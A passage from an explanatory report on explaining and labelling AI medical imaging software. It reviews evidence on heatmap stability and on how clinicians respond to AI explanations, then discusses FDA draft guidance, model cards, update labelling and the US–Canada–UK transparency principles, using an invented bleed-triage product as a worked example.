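| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 97.3% |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 93.6% |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 97.3% |

The model with the most stable heatmaps depended on the method used to generate them. InceptionV3 ranked first with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 ranked first with Grad-CAM++. The choice of method mattered even more for some diseases, such as COVID-19, where InceptionV3's overlap fell from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. A maker could therefore report whichever method made its product look more stable.

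Elangovan and Ting answer three objections. The first is that a single well-chosen method is enough, and they reply that there is no agreed way to match methods to networks. The second is that shifting heatmaps don't matter as long as predictions stay accurate, and they reply that the shifts undermine clinicians' trust. The third is that different methods measure different things and so ought to disagree. They partly accept this, but say it is why one method can't support a general claim.

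Elangovan and Ting's experiment is narrower than their argument. It compares heatmaps from a partly trained network with those from the finished one, and a heatmap might reasonably change as the network learns. It doesn't test whether the finished network's heatmaps stay similar when a little noise is added, which is how Lago and colleagues define consistency. Elangovan and Ting also recommend favouring designs like DenseNet201 when predictive performance is equivalent, noting that all three networks had an AUC above 0.99. But DenseNet201 misclassified 6.4% of images, more than twice the 2.7% of the other two, and few hospitals would accept that many more errors in exchange for steadier heatmaps.

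If a cleared product shows the output of one fixed explanation method, testing that method with that model is enough to support a claim about what appears on the screen, but not a broader claim that the model's reasoning is stable. Test results for Grad-CAM++ also provide little evidence about a later version that uses LayerCAM, even if both versions make identical predictions.

Elangovan and Ting want makers to name the heatmap method in their regulatory submissions and to validate again if they change it. They suggest that a predetermined change control plan could cover this. Makers should also rerun the explanation tests after each model update, because retraining can change the heatmaps even when accuracy holds steady. These recommendations are sensible, but they are not current requirements. They say that recent FDA guidance "requires" explainability in proportion to clinical risk, but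 the guidance they cite, from August 2025 on planned changes, is nonbinding.

### Usefulness: experiments with clinicians

An explanation that passes all the computer tests may still not be useful. Lago and colleagues divide usefulness into clinical relevance, meaning that the explanation addresses the decision at hand, and interpretability, meaning that a clinician who isn't an AI expert can understand it. The maker measures usefulness by having clinicians do the same task with and without the explanation.

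A test of an explanation has to measure its effect separately from the prediction's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs in three successive conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. A maker that compared only the unaided readings with the full product would report a gain of 6 percentage points, although the prediction alone accounts for 5.2 of them.

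Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions or diagnostic accuracy, 23 reported a positive effect. But the reviewers included the neurosurgeon experiment among their positive examples, so this tally partly reflects the benefit of AI predictions, not just of the explanations. The studies were small, with a median of 10 clinicians. The reviewers judged about 60% to be at high risk of bias, partly because they rated every study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk.

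In one of the stronger studies, emergency department physicians saw AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while treating patients and did not change their diagnoses.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* provides better evidence in favour of explanations, because it compared AI with an explanation against AI without one. Radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to images with and without a lesion, averaged 83.8% with the explanation and 79.1% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 8 percentage points.

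Both groups had a disease detection rate of 90.4%. If that rate is the share of lesions they caught, the whole improvement came from fewer false alarms, about 23 per 100 clear X-rays compared with 32. That would spare some patients a needless follow-up scan, but the explanation wouldn't have helped radiologists find more disease.

Written explanations can help too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups and gave each 20 cases with CT or MRI images. One group had no AI. The other three each saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in a different format: a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step explanation leading to a diagnosis.

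Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's diagnosis. The second figure has a wide confidence interval, from 0.3 to 14.2 points.

Part of that gain may come from better answers, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when asked to reason in steps and 75% when asked for a single diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the step-by-step explanation. They point out that this also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the model was correct, still favoured the step-by-step format.

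The experiment also did not test fidelity, which is whether an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its diagnosis. A language model's written reasons may not do this, but readers could still benefit from them if they make a clear argument.

In a breast cancer experiment with 28 clinicians, which Ud Din and colleagues rate as low risk for bias, increasingly detailed explanations were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic performance, with no effect on trust. Different types of explanation also help with different errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of cancer staging, one type helped radiologists check individual lesions and catch local mistakes, but it didn't help them judge the logic behind the overall stage. Radiologists most trusted the type closest to clinical reasoning, though it required more mental effort.

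### When the software is wrong

Experiments that include deliberate errors give little support for the idea that clinicians will reject a bad prediction when they see bad reasons for it. Device makers often present explanations as a safeguard on this basis.

The largest of these studies is by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, of whom 226 saw explanations of the AI's predictions and 231 did not. They judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. Physician's Weekly reports that each participant first saw two cases without AI to set a baseline, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one.

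With the standard model and explanations, accuracy was 4.4 percentage points above the baseline. With the biased model, it fell by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, according to MDedge. The explanations recovered little of the loss, even though they showed the model using irrelevant features. One such feature was low bone density in patients over 80, according to e-HAIL's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an account from the University of Michigan.

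The 4.4-point gain is the difference between AI plus explanation and no AI, so it can't be credited to the explanation alone. The participants also weren't radiologists, and they answered a web survey. Radiologists might recognize an absurd heatmap more easily.

Of the 220 physicians in the 2024 comparison of local and global explanations, 132 were radiologists. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with simulated AI advice that was correct for six and wrong for two. The local explanations put boxes around the relevant areas of the X-ray. The global ones showed a typical example of the suggested disease, with a statement that the AI had found the images similar.

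| | Local explanation (boxes) | Global explanation (typical example) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time on correct advice | 19 seconds | 23 seconds |

Boxes helped when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either type of explanation, and the small difference between the two could be due to chance. Physicians also accepted the advice faster when they saw boxes, whether or not it was correct. Yet they didn't rate boxes as significantly more useful, so a manufacturer can't rely on a satisfaction survey to detect such effects.

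This experiment had no group that saw AI advice without an explanation, so it can't show whether either type of explanation is better than none. Three radiologists created the explanations by hand to imitate a high-performing system. Real heatmaps are often less precise, and the benefit of boxes may be smaller in practice.

In the GPT-4 experiment, radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with a step-by-step explanation, and 25% to 31% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis. The researchers suggest that explaining the reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors, but these figures don't support that. When the model listed five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63% to 80% of cases. All these percentages are based on few cases, because the model was wrong on only about four or five of the 20 in most formats.

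The studies conflict partly because they measure different outcomes. Many measure trust, and 24 of the 33 that Ud Din and colleagues assessed on this outcome reported an increase. An earlier review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, found a positive association in four of seven imaging studies. But more trust improves care only when the software is right. Only six of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review explicitly tested safety, for example by including misclassified cases. Two of those found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. Both studies that found a benefit used displays designed to counter overreliance, such as one that presented contrasting arguments.

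A maker should therefore include enough AI errors in its reader study to learn from them. If BleedFlag is right on 95% of scans, a study of 200 scans contains only 10 errors. The maker could add scans that BleedFlag is known to misread and report the results for correct and incorrect predictions separately. It shouldn't add too many, though, because radiologists who notice frequent mistakes will become more suspicious than they would be at work. The study also needs three conditions: no AI, the prediction alone, and the prediction with the explanation.

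### Is validation more important than explanation?

Some critics think that makers and regulators should put this effort into testing the software's performance instead. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), as do Babic, Gerke and colleagues in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021).

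Ghassemi and her colleagues argue that a heatmap shows which area of an image influenced the model's output, but not how the model used that area. If the map covers part of a lung, the radiologist may assume that the model detected signs of pneumonia, when it could have responded to something else in the same place. Babic and colleagues object that most explanations come from a second procedure, added afterwards, that only approximates the original model. Both groups favour rigorous evidence that the software works over a requirement that it be explainable. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, although nobody fully understands how.

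Elangovan and Ting cite both articles to support the view that clinicians need trustworthy explanations before they adopt AI, which is strange because both articles warn against relying on explanations. They reply that unstable explanations damage trust even when predictions are correct, but this doesn't answer the critics, because a maker could also protect that trust by leaving out unreliable explanations.

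Performance tests give averages, but a radiologist has to decide about one patient. A radiologist who knows that BleedFlag catches 89% of bleeds still can't tell whether a particular alert is wrong. An outline of the suspected bleed lets them check the spot in seconds. The chest X-ray experiment, which found fewer false alarms, suggests that this sometimes works. However, the Jabbour experiment suggests that clinicians may miss even obvious signs of a faulty model, so an explanation can't make up for weak performance testing.

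Explanations can also expose faults that performance tests miss, such as a model's reliance on chest drains. A test on patients without drains would reveal this too, but only if someone thought to collect those images. This is a strong reason to use explanations during development, when engineers can examine hundreds of them together, but a much weaker reason to show one to a busy radiologist.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to, because Lago and colleagues' framework treats the explanation as one more feature to validate. US device law is already closer to the critics' position, since the special controls require performance testing but no explanations. A maker with a limited budget should likewise test the predictions first, especially on small bleeds and other difficult cases. If it then adds a heatmap, it should be able to show that radiologists read images better with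 the heatmap than with the prediction alone.

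## Writing the label and the model card

After testing its software, a maker must give users the results and the instructions they need. Federal regulations set out this duty in general terms. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists in far more detail what the labelling should contain.

### Adequate directions for use

Section 801.5 of the Code of Federal Regulations defines adequate directions for use as directions that let a layperson use a device safely and for its intended purposes. No manual could do that for BleedFlag, because reading a head CT takes years of training. Under section 801.109, the labelling of a prescription device must instead give a licensed practitioner enough information to use the device safely and for its intended purpose. That includes relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions, according to a summary in FDA's *Marketing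 Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). A device without adequate labelling is misbranded, and federal law prohibits shipping it across state lines.

Neither section mentions AI. In the draft, FDA suggests that a maker could satisfy them by giving clear information about the model, its performance and how it fits into the device. The draft's list is therefore one suggested way to meet a binding duty. If BleedFlag's maker knows that the software misses half of small bleeds and leaves this out of the manual, it may breach section 801.109 even if FDA never finalizes the draft. The special controls for triage software also apply.

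### Where the draft stands

FDA issued the draft on 7 January 2025 and took comments until 7 April, then gave it fairly low priority. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* does not include it among the final guidances on the A-list, and Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance* places it on the B-list. Taylor reports that FDA moved the draft to the top tier only in its fiscal 2027 list, which was open for comments until 30 November. No final version had appeared by early December.

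FDA's priority lists set goals rather than deadlines, and one of the seven final guidances on the 2027 lists is left over from the year before. Until FDA finishes this guidance, its web page carries the warning "Not for implementation".

### Inputs, output and automation

The draft's labelling section has 14 headings. FDA recommends beginning by stating that the device uses AI and explaining how the AI serves the intended use. Many models are opaque and rely on correlations that may not match any known biology, so users can't assume that the software will make mistakes in the same places a person would. In a product with several functions, the explanation may also cover how the AI and non-AI parts work together. BleedFlag uses a model to determine whether to raise an alert and ordinary messaging software to deliver it, so a hospital investigating a missing alert needs to know that either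 could have failed.

For the model's inputs, FDA recommends listing compatible scanners or their specifications, acceptable scan settings, the required system configuration and any steps the user must take to prepare the data. Users need these details because a model can fail on images unlike those it was tested on. The maker should also explain what happens when an input is missing. For example, a network fault might drop half the slices of a scan and leave BleedFlag unable to analyse the rest. If the worklist shows no flag, the radiologist can't distinguish this scan from one that the software analysed and did not flag. The maker needs to provide a separate "not analysed" message and should explain it in the manual.

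The maker needs to explain what the **output** means and how to use it. If a version of BleedFlag displayed a score of 0.94, many users would read it as a 94% chance of a bleed. That reading is right only if about 94 of every 100 scans with that score have a bleed, and the maker would have to check this. Otherwise, the score may be useful only for ranking scans.

The maker should also state the intended degree of automation. BleedFlag sends alerts without anyone's approval, but a radiologist chooses which scan to open and reads every scan. If the maker leaves this out, a hospital might assume that the software handles more of the work than it does.

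### The data and the results

A high-level description of the model's **architecture** is probably the least useful item for a radiologist, and one line is enough. Knowing that a model is a "convolutional neural network" doesn't help a radiologist decide whether to believe an alert. The description has some value when the product shows heatmaps, because Elangovan and Ting found that heatmap stability depends on the network as well as the heatmap method.

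The **development data** matter more. FDA recommends stating their sources, study sites, sample size and demographic make-up, and how experts established the correct answers. A hospital can then compare the patients in the training data with its own. If BleedFlag was trained only on data from adults at two city hospitals, a rural hospital has reason to test the software locally before relying on it.

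The **validation data** need the same details, along with the study design and the main targets the maker set in advance. Readers can then check whether the software met those targets.

The study design also affects how precise the results are. Suppose BleedFlag's test set has 200 scans with bleeds, five from each of 40 patients. Scans of the same patient tend to be similarly easy or hard for the device to read. A standard correction divides the number of scans by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of scans per patient and ρ is how strongly results for the same patient agree, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.6, the divisor is 3.4, so the 200 scans provide about as much information as 59 scans from different patients. For a sensitivity of 89%, the 95% confidence interval widens from 84–93% to about 79–95%. FDA warns in Appendix C of the draft that ignoring repeated measurements can make an interval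 too narrow.

FDA lists sensitivity, specificity and predictive values as examples of **performance metrics**, and recommends a confidence interval for every estimate. A sensitivity of 90% could come from detecting 9 of 10 bleeds, with an interval of roughly 60% to 98%, or 900 of 1,000, with an interval of roughly 88% to 92%.

FDA also recommends reporting results for important **subgroups**, generally by patient characteristics such as age, sex and disease severity, by hospital site and by equipment. If a maker compares 20 unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences exist, there is still a 64% chance that at least one comparison will show a significant difference. The maker should therefore choose the important subgroups before the test and report the number of cases in each, so that readers can judge an odd result.

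Automatic quality checks can make all of these figures look better than they should. Suppose BleedFlag rejects 20 of 200 bleed scans as too poor to analyse and catches 171 of the other 180, so the maker could advertise a sensitivity of 95%. If the rejected scans were hard cases that the software would have missed, the sensitivity for all 200 would be 85.5%. In Appendix C, FDA recommends checking how many cases the software rejects and calculating this worst case. The labelling list has no separate line for rejected scans, but a maker should report them beside the sensitivity, because those patients get no benefit from the product.

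### Limitations, settings and installation

FDA recommends describing all known limitations, including those too minor for a formal warning. It gives the example of a training set with only a few patients who had a rare form of a disease. If the software suggests that form, the clinician would benefit from knowing how little data supports the suggestion. But a long list of trivial limitations could make the serious ones easy to miss, so BleedFlag's maker should list small bleeds first.

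**Customization** deserves a detailed explanation because a hospital's settings can change the product's accuracy. Suppose BleedFlag has a standard setting, with 89% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a sensitive setting, with 94% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Among 1,000 scans, 100 of them with a bleed, the sensitive setting would catch five more bleeds and raise 90 more false alerts. A radiologist who works at two hospitals needs to know which setting each one uses. FDA recommends explaining who can change the setting, when each is appropriate and how users can see the current one. It also recommends reporting performance for each setting, including by subgroup.

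The **installation** instructions should explain how to connect the software to the hospital's systems and ensure the data are suitable. FDA points out that a hospital and a maker may both have a field called "sex", but one may record sex at birth and the other self-reported sex. BleedFlag could have a similar problem with scan names. If a hospital files scans with and without contrast dye under "CT head", a filter based on that name would send the software images it wasn't built for.

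If users must monitor the device to keep it safe and effective, the labelling should describe the monitoring tools and how to use them. The draft also recommends separate material, at a suitable reading level, for patients and caregivers who will use a device. FDA counts anyone who interprets a device's result or makes decisions based on it as a user, even if someone else operates the device. BleedFlag's alerts go only to radiologists, so its maker can leave out the patient and caregiver material.

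### Explaining a heatmap

A heatmap falls under the heading "Metrics and Visualizations", where FDA recommends explaining any additional metric or visualization that adds context to the model's output. The one-sentence item doesn't name heatmaps, but elsewhere in the draft FDA gives them as an example of a display that users may be able to switch on or off. For such options, FDA recommends that the application describe the possible effect on users' decisions.

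A maker could technically cover this item with "the coloured areas show regions of interest", which would be nearly useless. For a version of BleedFlag that may mark the scan, a better explanation might read:

> The colours show which parts of the scan most affected BleedFlag's score, as estimated by a method called Grad-CAM. Red areas affected it most. The colours do not outline the bleed, and an area without colour may still contain one. In a test on 200 scans with a bleed, the reddest point fell inside the bleed in 150 (75%; 95% confidence interval 69% to 80%).

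The opening sentence is a claim about fidelity, so the maker would need evidence for it, such as a deletion test. The last sentence goes beyond what FDA recommends for this item, but without it a radiologist could not know that the reddest point misses the bleed a quarter of the time.

In Appendix B, FDA warns that explainability tools can significantly mislead users if the maker has not designed them well and validated them for those users. It recommends appropriate testing but does not specify a method there. A reader study that separates the explanation's effect from the prediction's would be a sensible choice.

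### Giving users the right information at the right time

FDA's definition of transparency in Appendix B requires that people can understand the information and act on it. A complete 90-page manual would fail this definition if nobody could find the information they needed.

FDA recommends starting with where and how people will use the product, then identifying each user's tasks and what could go wrong if information were missing or misunderstood. The maker decides when each user needs which facts, builds them into the product, and checks that users receive and understand them. It should begin during design, since late changes to the screen may require new tests. For BleedFlag, the work might produce a plan like this:

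| User | Decision | Information needed | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital buyer | Whether the product suits its patients | Results by subgroup, and the test population | Model card |
| IT staff | Which scans to send | Compatible scanners and scan types | Installation guide |
| Radiologist in training | How far to rely on alerts | Weakness on small bleeds | Training cases |
| Radiologist at work | Which scan to open next | Whether BleedFlag has analysed each scan | Worklist |

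FDA also says that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in a subgroup, may not be enough to control it. If BleedFlag misses half of small bleeds, disclosing this in the manual does not improve detection. The maker may have to retrain the model, lower its alert threshold or narrow the indications. Disclosure helps more in triage than it would in a product that replaced the radiologist, because in triage a radiologist still reads every scan.

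In the appendix, FDA writes that appropriate transparency information can more than double people's willingness to use a device, but gives no source there. Even if the figure is right, willingness is a poor measure of good labelling, because a model card that accurately describes a weak product should make some buyers less willing to use it.

Appendix D recommends testing whether users can find and apply important information. BleedFlag's maker could show 15 radiologists a worklist with an unflagged scan of a patient who fell an hour ago and ask what they would do next. If several said the scan could wait because BleedFlag had cleared it, the maker would need to change the display, even if the manual was clear.

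### FDA's example card and summary

A model card gathers the main facts about an AI model in a short, structured form. FDA does not require one, but Appendix E of the draft has an example that makers may adapt for the labelling or the public 510(k) summary. It groups the facts as follows:

- Device information, such as the version, release date and architecture
- Regulatory status, for cards outside the public summary
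- A description covering users, intended use, inputs, outputs and automation
- Performance and limitations, including test data and known gaps
- Risk management, including updates and monitoring
- Development data

FDA based the order on user research and designed it for people without technical training. The agency also recommends expandable on-screen sections, although the public summary is a fixed PDF.

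Appendix F applies the format to an invented product that screens heart recordings (ECGs) for "Disease X". The test included 25,000 patients from five health systems, 5,000 of whom had the disease. The software detected 4,200 of those cases, a sensitivity of 84%, with a 95% confidence interval of 82.9% to 85%. The maker had set a target in advance of at least 75% for the lower end of that interval.

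The best part is a plain-language passage that gives numbers of patients instead of percentages. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, the software would correctly identify 168 and wrongly flag 136 who don't have it. These numbers are easier to understand than a positive predictive value of 55%, and makers of imaging software could do the same.

The card is less successful. It spans more than three pages of the draft, and several entries state only that the maker did a type of testing and supplied the paperwork, which doesn't help a clinician. It gives accuracy only for all patients combined. The subgroup results are elsewhere in the summary, with placeholders instead of confidence intervals because the product is fictitious.

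The card omits the confidence intervals that would show how uncertain the results are for each group. It warns that performance may be uncertain in people under 40, who made up 10% of the 25,000 people in the data, or 2,500. If a fifth of them had the disease, the interval for their 84.9% sensitivity would be about 82% to 88%. The card has no warning for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who made up 0.3% of the data, or 75 people. Perhaps 15 of them had the disease, in which case the interval for their 83.6% sensitivity would be about 59% to 95%. A maker that follows this example should decide whether a group needs a warning by the number of cases in it, not by the group's share of the dataset.

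### A model card for BleedFlag

This invented card uses the earlier test of BleedFlag's triage version on 200 scans with bleeds, and adds 800 scans without one.

| Item | BleedFlag 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Release and model | March 2026; convolutional neural network |
| For | Radiologists reading head CT without contrast dye, in adults scanned in an emergency department for suspected bleeding |
| Output | An alert, no alert, or "not analysed" |
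| Automation | Sends alerts automatically; a radiologist reads every scan |
| Test data | 1,000 scans, one per patient, from five US hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Correct answer | Agreement of at least two of three specialist radiologists |
| Sensitivity, all bleeds | 89% (178 of 200; 95% interval 84% to 93%) |
| Sensitivity, small bleeds | **50% (20 of 40; 35% to 65%)** |
| Sensitivity, large bleeds | 99% (158 of 160; 96% to 100%) |
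| Specificity | 90% (720 of 800; 88% to 92%) |
| Scans not analysed | None of the 1,000 |
| Main limitations | Misses about half of small bleeds; not tested in children; no alert does not rule out a bleed |
| Training data | 20,000 adult scans from three US hospitals; few small bleeds |
| Heatmap or other display | None |
| Updates | FDA has authorized a plan for future changes; see the version history |

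The intervals come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For all bleeds, p is 178 ÷ 200 = 0.89. The centre is 0.883 and the half-width is 0.044, so the interval is 83.9% to 92.6%. For the 4,200 of 5,000 cases in FDA's example, the formula gives 83.0% to 85.0%, almost exactly the interval in the example.

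A simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when a proportion is close to 100%. For large bleeds, it gives an impossible upper limit of 100.5%.

The 89% average depends on the share of small bleeds in the test. If half of a hospital's bleeds were small, BleedFlag would catch about 0.5 × 98.75% + 0.5 × 50% = 74% of them, well below the bottom of the interval printed for all bleeds. That interval accounts for chance variation among similar patients, but not for a different mix of patients. The maker should place the result for small bleeds directly below the average so that buyers see both.

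The card leaves out some things that BleedFlag's labelling must contain, such as the evidence that triage works. The card can go at the front of the manual but can't replace it.

### Changing the label after an update

BleedFlag's maker would probably want to fix the problem with small bleeds soon after launch. With an authorized predetermined change control plan, it can do so without a new 510(k), but it then has to update the labelling because the original test results no longer match the software.

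FDA's current advice is in its final guidance of August 2025, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the labelling should state that the device contains machine learning and has an authorized change control plan. After each update, the labelling should summarize the change, the supporting evidence and any effect on inputs or outputs, and explain how users will learn about changes, for example through release notes or a version history.

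In the December 2024 version, which the August 2025 guidance replaced, FDA gave as its reasons that users may have to install updates themselves and that an update may change the device's performance, its inputs or how they should use it. In that version, FDA also recommended summarizing current performance, describing the data behind the change and explaining how the maker implemented it.

The guidance is nonbinding, but the statute lets FDA require the labelling users need to use the device safely and effectively as it changes under its plan. A new version or model also needs a new unique device identifier, the code hospitals and regulators use to tell products apart.

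Suppose BleedFlag's plan allows retraining on more small bleeds if a fresh test meets two conditions. The lower end of the confidence interval must be at least 60% for sensitivity on small bleeds and at least 85% for specificity. Version 1.1 catches 78 of 100 small bleeds and correctly clears 712 of 800 scans without one. The intervals are 69% to 85% and 87% to 91%, so it passes. The version history might read:

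> **Version 1.1, November 2026.** We retrained the model with 3,000 additional scans showing small bleeds. Sensitivity for small bleeds is now 78% (69% to 85%), up from 50% (35% to 65%). Specificity is now 89% (87% to 91%), down from 90% (88% to 92%), so you may see slightly more false alerts. Compatible scanners, users and alerts have not changed.

The old and new figures come from different test sets, so the new scans might simply be easier. Running version 1.0 on the new set would give a fair comparison, and the maker should report that result too.

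If version 1.1 had correctly marked only 696 of the 800 scans without bleeds as negative, its specificity would have been 87%, with a confidence interval lower bound of about 84.5%. It would have failed the plan's condition even though it found many more small bleeds. Releasing it anyway would deviate from the plan, which could make the device adulterated or misbranded. The maker would probably have to file a new 510(k) for that version or keep working on the model.

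The plan also limits how far the label can change, because updates must stay within the intended use and generally within the indications. Brown and Szewczyk describe an FDA example in which the maker of a skin-lesion product could use a plan to expand its list of inputs to include smartphones that meet minimum camera specifications, but not to offer the product directly to patients. BleedFlag's maker likewise could not use its retraining plan to add children to the label.

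Local updates are harder to label because a plan can allow a model to adapt to one hospital, and two hospitals with the same product could then have models that perform differently. A single national sensitivity figure would not accurately describe either model, so the maker would need to give each hospital its own results and version history.

If an automatic update changes BleedFlag overnight, few radiologists will check the manual the next morning. A short message with a link to the version history, shown when they next open the worklist, would reach more of them.

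### What commenters objected to

Healthcare IT News' *FDA offers new draft guidance to developers of AI-enabled medical devices* reports that FDA specifically asked for comments on what information users should receive. The docket had 48 submissions when the comment period closed, according to Medmarc. Some commenters questioned whether the guidance should cover all kinds of AI or only the more advanced ones.

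A narrower scope would make sense for some items. In the draft, FDA acknowledges that a user can generally follow a simple decision tree, while a deep neural network may be impossible to explain completely, so the maker of a decision tree has less to explain about how it works. But a decision tree can also fail in children or on one brand of scanner, so the recommendations on test data, subgroups and limitations should still apply to it.

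McCarty (2025) reports in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions* that two major trade associations argued the draft is at least somewhat redundant with existing FDA guidance. They are partly right. FDA says it repeats some recommendations from other guidances to help makers apply them to AI, and the cybersecurity section draws heavily on an earlier document. The objection is weaker for the labelling list and the model card, which bring together AI-specific details that a maker would otherwise have to work out from general rules.

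Length is also a reasonable concern, because a maker that answered all 14 headings fully, with subgroup results for every setting, could produce a document that few clinicians would read. In Appendix B, FDA advises considering when extra information makes a product harder to understand. A one-page card followed by the full tables would give buyers the detail without making radiologists search through it.

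The draft handles trade secrets inconsistently. FDA tells makers to leave them out of the public summary, but the labelling list includes no such exception. The December 2024 guidance on change control plans included one for both the summary and the labelling. Competitors can often get a product's manual from a customer, so a maker might reasonably want to omit the name of a company that supplied its training scans or the details of its network design. FDA could add the exception to the final version, but the exception should not cover test results or known weaknesses, since a radiologist needs those to use the product safely.

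## Applying the US, Canadian and UK transparency principles

FDA's draft guidance lists what makers should tell users in the United States. A maker that also sells in Canada or the UK can work from a shorter set of principles, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, which FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) wrote together and published in June 2024. Each regulator has a version on its own website, with only small differences in wording. The regulators describe the principles as "considerations", so they aren't binding.

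### The 2021 principles behind them

MHRA's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) is the UK copy of ten earlier principles from the same three regulators. The principles cover a product's whole life, from choosing data that represent the intended patients to watching for a drop in performance after release. The 2024 transparency principles build mainly on two of them.

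Principle 7 concerns the "human-AI team". When a clinician works with the model, the developer should consider whether people can interpret its outputs and judge the team's results "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". Suppose BleedFlag's maker has two models for the detection version. On its own, model A catches 92% of bleeds and model B catches 89%. Radiologists catch 94% with A but 96% with B, because B draws tidier outlines that they can check faster. If false alarms are similar, B is the better choice under principle 7.

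The maker doesn't have to reveal how the model works to follow this principle. A radiologist can interpret "suspected bleed" correctly without knowing why the software produced that result.

Principle 9 asks for "clear, essential information". Users should have ready access to:

- the intended use and indications
- performance in appropriate subgroups
- the characteristics of the training and test data
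- acceptable inputs
- known limitations
- how to interpret the interface and fit the model into clinical work

Makers should also tell users about updates, give them a way to raise concerns with the developer, and share the basis for the model's decisions "when available". The regulators kept the "when available" condition in 2024.

### Who, why, what, where, when and how

The 2024 principles answer six questions. The table applies them to BleedFlag's triage version.

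| Question | What the regulators suggest | What BleedFlag's maker might do |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Inform users, patients and people who make decisions about the device | Write for radiologists, hospital buyers and the patients whose scans it checks |
| Why | Help people use the device safely, weigh its risks and notice errors or bias | Put the weak result for small bleeds where buyers will see it |
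| What | Share eight kinds of information, from intended use to upkeep | Record where each of the eight appears |
| Where | Use the screen as well as the manual | Show "not analysed" and the version number in the worklist |
| When | Match the information to the stage of buying, using or updating the device | Give buyers the test results, and notify radiologists when version 1.1 arrives |
| How | Design with users, then test and revise | Watch radiologists use the worklist and fix what they misread |

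Under "who", the 2024 principles also include patients who receive care with the device, whereas FDA's draft recommends patient material only for devices that patients or caregivers use. Someone having an emergency head CT won't read BleedFlag's manual, but a hospital leaflet could explain that software may alert a doctor to the scan sooner and that a radiologist reads every scan, whether or not the software flags it.

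"Where" covers everything the user sees, hears or touches, including training, packaging and alarms. The regulators suggest making on-screen information "personalized, adaptive and reciprocal" but don't define those words. "Reciprocal" presumably means that users can also send information to the maker. A worklist button for reporting false alerts would allow this and give users the channel for concerns recommended in principle 9.

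Under "when", the regulators suggest showing a warning if an input has certain features. BleedFlag could read the patient's age from the scan file and display "not tested in children" for a 12-year-old. The maker would have to choose these triggers sparingly. In a hospital that does 200 head CTs a day, radiologists may well read a warning that appears on 2% of scans, or four times a day, but most would soon ignore one that appears on 40%, or 80 times a day.

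### What "available and easily understood" means

The regulators call it "valuable" to share the basis of an output, or other information on how the model produced it, "when this information is available and easily understood". They encourage sharing this information but don't require it for every device, even when both conditions hold.

The same document is inconsistent about the conditions, since its definition of transparency and its summary table both say only "when available". A maker that read only the table might think a confusing explanation was still worth showing. The longer wording is the better guide because the regulators ask throughout for information that suits its audience.

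"Available" is the harder condition to apply. If it covers only explanations the maker already has, a maker could avoid the condition by never building one. If it also covers explanations the maker could produce with reasonable effort, almost every image-reading product would qualify, because an engineer with access to a typical image classifier can generate a heatmap. But a heatmap that doesn't reflect what the model used isn't logic in the regulators' sense. A sensible working rule is to treat logic as available when the maker has an explanation that has passed a fidelity test.

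What counts as "easily understood" has to depend on the user. A concept score may be useful to an engineer but probably not to a radiologist with a full queue at 3 a.m.

The conditions apply only to logic. The regulators attach no such conditions to performance, training data or limitations, so a maker can't use an opaque model as a reason to leave those out.

### Arguments for and against the condition

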